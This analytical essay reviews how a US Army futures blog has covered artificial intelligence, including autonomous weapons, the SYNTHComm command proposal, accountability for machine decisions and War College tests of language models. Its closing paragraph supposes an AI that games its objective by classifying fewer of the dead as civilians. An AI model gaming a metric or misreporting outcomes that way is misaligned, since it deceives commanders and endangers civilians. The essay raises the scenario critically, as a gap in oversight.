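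The clearest outsiders on the blog tend to be people the staff sought out. The baseball writer Keith Law (no. 262), the television writer Ronald D. Moore (no. 331) and the novelist Malka Older (no. 335) all appeared as interview guests. Most of the people who wrote their own posts or papers were soldiers, former soldiers, officials or security scholars. The blog brings the Army ideas from outside its own headquarters, but fewer from outside the defence world. It is impossible to know how much of this results from the staff's choices, because they don't publish how many ordinary submissions they reject or why.

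## What the blog has said about artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is one of the blog's most frequent subjects. An archived list of web addresses covers about 510 numbered posts, up to no. 515, and 31 of their titles mention AI, machine learning or ChatGPT. China or its army appears in 27 titles, and Russia and wargaming appear in 12 each. Seven titles mention the climate, the last in April 2021. Other posts cover drones, propaganda, megacities, gene editing, pandemics and the Arctic, and occasionally narrower subjects such as mobile nuclear power or tunnel fighting in Singapore.

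The post titles that name AI fall into two clusters. Twenty are between no. 11 and no. 311 (March 2021). None of the next 130 or so titles names AI. The other eleven are between no. 443 (May 2023) and no. 515, and make up about one in seven titles in that range.

Titles are a crude measure of coverage. At the end of no. 443, the staff listed two posts from the apparent gap as related reading, "Algorithms of Armageddon" (no. 338) and "There Will Be Data" (no. 420). Still, the pattern is a little awkward for a blog meant to anticipate new technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the staff first put it in a title five months later. They did better with no. 55, "Influence at Machine Speed: The Coming of AI-Powered Propaganda", from around mid-2018.

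### The shrinking decision loop

James Giordano and Elise Annett wrote no. 595, "The Evolution of the Loop", which Chauhan posted on 8 October 2026. Both work at the Defense Department's National Defense University. Giordano was already a regular contributor. The reading list in The Convergence's *One brain chip, please! Neuro-AI with two of the Maddest Scientists!* includes three earlier posts on brain science and genetics that he wrote or co-wrote.

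No. 595 is about command and control, which means making decisions, passing on orders and keeping the many parts of a force working towards the same end. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) describes the Army's overhaul of how it does this, called Next Generation Command and Control. Giordano and Annett think AI raises a problem that better equipment won't solve. The Army's philosophy of "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it, assumes that the subordinates are people.

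They base their argument on the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, a model by the American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd. A pilot sees an enemy aircraft, works out what it is doing, chooses a response and carries it out, then starts again. Whoever completes the loop faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has already changed.

Older technology mostly gave commanders more to look at. AI, according to Giordano and Annett, takes part in all four stages:

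- Sensors watch continuously (observe).
- Software combines their data and picks out patterns (orient).
- Predictive programs recommend a course of action (decide).
- Partly or fully autonomous weapons carry it out (act).

The time between sensing and acting shrinks until a person can hardly intervene meaningfully, which the blog calls "cognitive compression". An army that insists on human decisions throughout may then lose to one that doesn't. The blog also argues that drones matter less as individual aircraft than as members of a network that share information and adapt together. This makes human control harder, because when a decision is spread over forty drones, there is no single moment at which an officer could stop it.

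The argument is plausible for some decisions and much weaker for others. A crew defending itself against incoming drones may have only seconds. Warships have had guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles for decades, so this kind of compression isn't new. But choosing which town to attack, or whether to attack at all, usually takes hours or days, and a commander who hurries such a choice because the software is ready gives up time without gaining anything. Giordano and Annett write of decisions that "often" need to happen within seconds, but they don't distinguish these from slower decisions when they define cognitive compression.

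### Synthesized Command and Control

Their remedy is Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, which they had already described in *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense.

The article begins by criticizing the usual safeguard, the rule that no machine may kill without a person's approval. By the time the software asks for approval, it may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person chooses only among the options it offers. Requiring approval at every earlier step would restore control but lose the software's speed. The best part of the article is its explanation of how an army could keep a human "in the loop" on paper while the software made the important choices.

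Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intentions into the software before the fighting starts. They borrow their mathematics from signal processing, where engineers describe a sound as a mixture of low and high frequencies. Here the mixture is a machine's behaviour, written A(f), where f is how quickly a given part of it changes. Low frequencies stand for things that should hardly change during an operation, such as the commander's aims and policy limits. High frequencies stand for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), turns each part up or down, much as an equaliser turns up the bass, and the result is the behaviour that actually occurs, S(f). The simplest version would be:

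S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

The weights can change with the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The group is also working on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between true and false, so that human and machine could share authority in varying proportions.

The article's engineering is still a sketch, with no values for the functions, no worked example and no simulation. It also defines S(f) inconsistently, as the system's actual behaviour in the text but as "supervisory constraints" in the diagram's caption.

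Sorting behaviour by speed raises a deeper problem. The rule against shooting someone who surrenders never changes, so it belongs with the low frequencies, but whether a particular soldier has surrendered can change in a second. Weights that damp quick reactions may make the system too slow to respond to a white flag, while weights that favour them may also let through hasty reactions that the commander would have forbidden. Annett and Giordano say that the weighting will respond to context, but that requires the software to read the context correctly, which is what a commander would be worried about.

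### Who answers for a mistake?

In the editor's note to no. 595, the staff say that SYNTHComm would ensure that "moral accountability" stays firmly with humans. Annett and Giordano (2026) were more cautious in May, writing in the abstract of their article that the approach "can support accountability".

Suppose drones under this system destroy an ambulance. An investigator would want to know who chose the settings, whether that person could have foreseen the attack, and whether anybody could have stopped it. On the first question, Annett and Giordano hold that responsibility should extend to "the architecture that produces" a decision, and that command includes configuring its limits. That is reasonable, since an officer who sets the conditions for a weapon's use should answer for them, as officers already do when they lay a minefield. But a commander, several programmers, a testing team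 and a lawyer might all have shaped the settings, and the article doesn't divide the blame among them.

It is no more specific about the other two points. Annett and Giordano mention "validation mechanisms" and "accountability structures" without describing any. They don't explain how a commander, who probably can't read a weighting function, would check that the function matches the intention behind it, or what records would let an investigator reconstruct a decision made in half a second. According to the caption to their diagram, influence moves from supervision to the machine as conditions become more dynamic, which is when surprises are most likely. SYNTHComm moves responsibility to an earlier moment, which may well be right, but it doesn't yet show how a commander could carry that responsibility in practice.

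White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, reached a similar position six weeks before no. 595 and gave commanders more concrete advice. White expects the loop to collapse into "Predict-Act", in which a program forecasts an event and responds automatically once its confidence passes a set level. Enemies can deceive such programs, rare events can cause them to fail, and two opposing systems may react to each other and create a crisis that neither side wanted. White therefore wants commanders, before the fighting starts, to set strict confidence levels, test the programs under stress and install automatic cut-offs. These measures could fail too, but a court could at least ask an officer why the confidence level was 70 per cent and not 95.

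Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, raise an objection that applies to both schemes. They argue that commanders develop judgement by using it, and that AI weakens it through automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine. They also worry that if everyone relies on the same models, nobody will notice what those models miss. Their argument is based on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, rather than on measurements of commanders at work. If they are right, the officers who set the limits in advance will gradually become worse at setting them.

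### Does AI change what war is?

In October 2018, *The tenth man* (post no. 90) addressed a more basic question, whether war has an unchanging nature. Peter Layton, a visiting fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, wrote it for the blog's series of dissenting posts. Both sides of the dispute quoted Clausewitz. James Mattis, then the US defence secretary, had thought war's nature was unchanging, but progress in AI made him unsure.

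Defenders of the traditional view say that war will always be violent and chaotic because it always has been. Layton thought they also assumed that infantry win wars by occupying ground, in a kind of fighting that a Greek foot soldier of 2,500 years ago would have recognised. If machines did the decisive fighting, the history of infantry would no longer be a reliable guide to future wars.

The dispute remains unresolved. A later contributor to Military Strategy Magazine thought the AI systems then available would probably not change the nature of war or break Clausewitz's trinity of passion, chance and policy. Both sides can find support in the war in Ukraine. Giordano and Annett point to weapons there that find their own targets with less and less supervision, but soldiers are still dying to hold trenches and villages.

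### A warning about hype

The blog published the sharpest criticism of military technology forecasts that can be tied to it. In post no. 134, "On Hype and Hyperwar" (spring 2019), Collin Meisel and Jonathan Moyer of the University of Denver's Pardee Center complained that too much discussion of future war was speculation inspired by science fiction. Their examples were quantum artificial intelligence and "self-constructing robotic 'cyburgs'". A listing by the university's Korbel school of international studies preserves the post's opening sentence but wrongly gives the title as *On War and Hyperwar* and the date as 2024.

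The first example may have been aimed at the blog itself, which had published post no. 112 only 22 posts earlier. The title of that post mentions quantum artificial intelligence, a "quantum multiverse" and a "strategy for everything". According to the summary in the Pardee Center's *On Hype and Hyperwar*, Meisel and Moyer wanted forecasters to start from data, especially on slow changes in population and wealth among the great powers and in poorer countries.

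They had a good point about method. Demographers can say a fair amount about the number of 20-year-olds in 2035 because those people are already alive, and nobody can make a comparable forecast about a quantum multiverse. But anyone who took their advice as a reason to discount AI would have been mistaken, because ordinary, non-quantum AI has since changed much faster than populations do. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's platform for generative AI, had reached 1.5 million users by the summer of 2026. No outsider seems to have published a comparison of the blog's own technology forecasts with what happened.

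### The blog meets ChatGPT

Nos. 443 and 445, both from May 2023, show how the staff first reacted to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. For no. 443, they interviewed Robert Solano, a lieutenant colonel who ran the Defense Contract Management Agency's office at a Boeing plant in Arizona. The agency checks that contractors deliver what the military paid for.

In The Convergence's *Hey, ChatGPT, Help Me Win This Contract!* (2023), Solano argued that a program that drafts proposals could help small firms compete for government work. Bidders must answer a long request in the right format and official language. Large contractors employ people to do this, but small ones often can't afford to. He also warned that if the firms with the best AI won the contracts, small companies would face a new barrier and the government might not get the best value.

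This was sensible, and unusually concrete for the blog. But the staff's summary, which said that language models could interpret policy and legal terms, didn't warn that the models sometimes make things up, which matters a good deal in a contract. Judging by the figures for GenAI.mil, the "wide-spread adoption" the staff were wondering about seems to have largely arrived. The figures don't show whether small firms now win more work.

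Two weeks later the staff interviewed ChatGPT, under the name "Chatty Cathy", for The Convergence's *Chatty Cathy, Open the Pod Bay Doors*. They asked it about future warfare and put questions to it from the initiative's followers. In the editor's note, The Convergence promised "her" thoughts on technology trends. The staff advertised the episode with a prediction that AI, robotics and cyber-warfare could combine to produce weapons that make decisions in real time.

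That has held up, since Giordano and Annett now write about such weapons as a fact of the war in Ukraine. But it was hardly a forecast, because people had been predicting autonomous weapons for years in the published text that ChatGPT learned from. The episode was a worthwhile demonstration of what the new tool could do, but it gave the staff conventional opinion, while the initiative exists to find outside ideas.

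### The study aid at the War College

No. 455, from July 2023, is more useful because it reports a test. Joe Buffamante, a Marine lieutenant colonel, was a student at the Army War College, where senior officers study strategy. He worked with Billy Barry, a professor there, on a language model that drew on a fixed collection of approved texts. For each assignment he handed in three papers: one by the AI, one by himself, and one they produced together. His professors, who didn't know which was which, gave the joint papers the best grades, according to The Convergence's *The AI Study Buddy at the Army War College* (2023).

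Blind grading was a strength, but there was only one student, and the published summary gives neither the number of assignments nor the grades. He also wrote on the same question more than once, so if he wrote the joint paper last, practice may explain some of the improvement.

Buffamante described several faults. Students had to be in the same room as the machine. They couldn't tell where its answers came from, so they trusted those answers less. It couldn't follow a live conversation, which made it useless for urgent decisions. In their introduction, the staff were much more optimistic. They looked forward to a "Patton in the Pocket", an AI adviser that would help commanders choose a plan at machine speed, and to leaders with more room for *coup d'œil*, the ability to grasp a situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat use the same phrase for the skill they expect AI to destroy.

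The staff took the result as a sign that AI on its own might be less transformative than people thought. Later results count against that reading. Barry returned in October 2024 with a colleague, Blair Wilcox, to describe in The Convergence's *Hybrid Intelligence* (2024) how they had used the study aid, by then called TIM, to pass a War College course. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that three faculty panels gave the college's final oral examination to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in early 2026, and that all four passed without seeing the core course materials. The models performed worse under pressure, which War Room (2026), the college's online journal, took as proof that human judgement remains indispensable, but this is better evidence of how those four models performed on those days. It is still an open question whether a person and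 an AI together do best, which was Buffamante's main finding, because the panels didn't examine any mixed teams.

The staff wrote in no. 455 that a future system might answer as a Chinese operations officer would, and this has come close to happening. In November 2025, students at the Army's Command and General Staff College ran an exercise in which AI generated the enemy's reactions and the students checked them, according to a photo caption in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026).

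### Which dangers get attention

Speed of decision is the blog's oldest AI theme and perhaps its most persistent. James Mancillas wrote no. 198, on AI in military operations, around the end of 2019, and the staff were still quoting him in 2023. They used his argument that AI could overcome the limits of human thinking in a July editor's note, reprinted by USC ICT (2023), and his prediction that AI would disrupt military decision cycles in August.

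China's programme comes up nearly as often. The notes to posts 445 and 459 contain almost the same passage about Xi Jinping's plan to mechanise his forces, connect them and equip them with AI all at once. Posts 455, 459 and 512 cover training and education, and post 595 focuses on human control.

The staff give less space to how the AI might go wrong. Two examples are Buffamante's complaint about unknown sources and a finding, in the July 2023 post, that people are more willing to reveal confidential information to a virtual human than to a real one, which should worry an intelligence staff. In the note to no. 459, The Convergence's *The AI Study Buddy at the Army War College Part 2* (2023), the staff treat over-reliance on AI as a weakness in an adversary that the United States might exploit. They don't ask there whether an adversary could exploit the same weakness in the Army.

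These interviews and notes also don't deal with a model that acts against its instructions. In their May article, Annett and Giordano mention the Terminator films only to say that nobody wants such a future, and then assume that a system will behave as its weights direct. But a capable system can satisfy a rule as written and still defeat its purpose. If software scores well by reporting few civilian casualties, for example, it might learn to classify fewer of the dead as civilians, while W(f) stayed exactly as the commander had left it.
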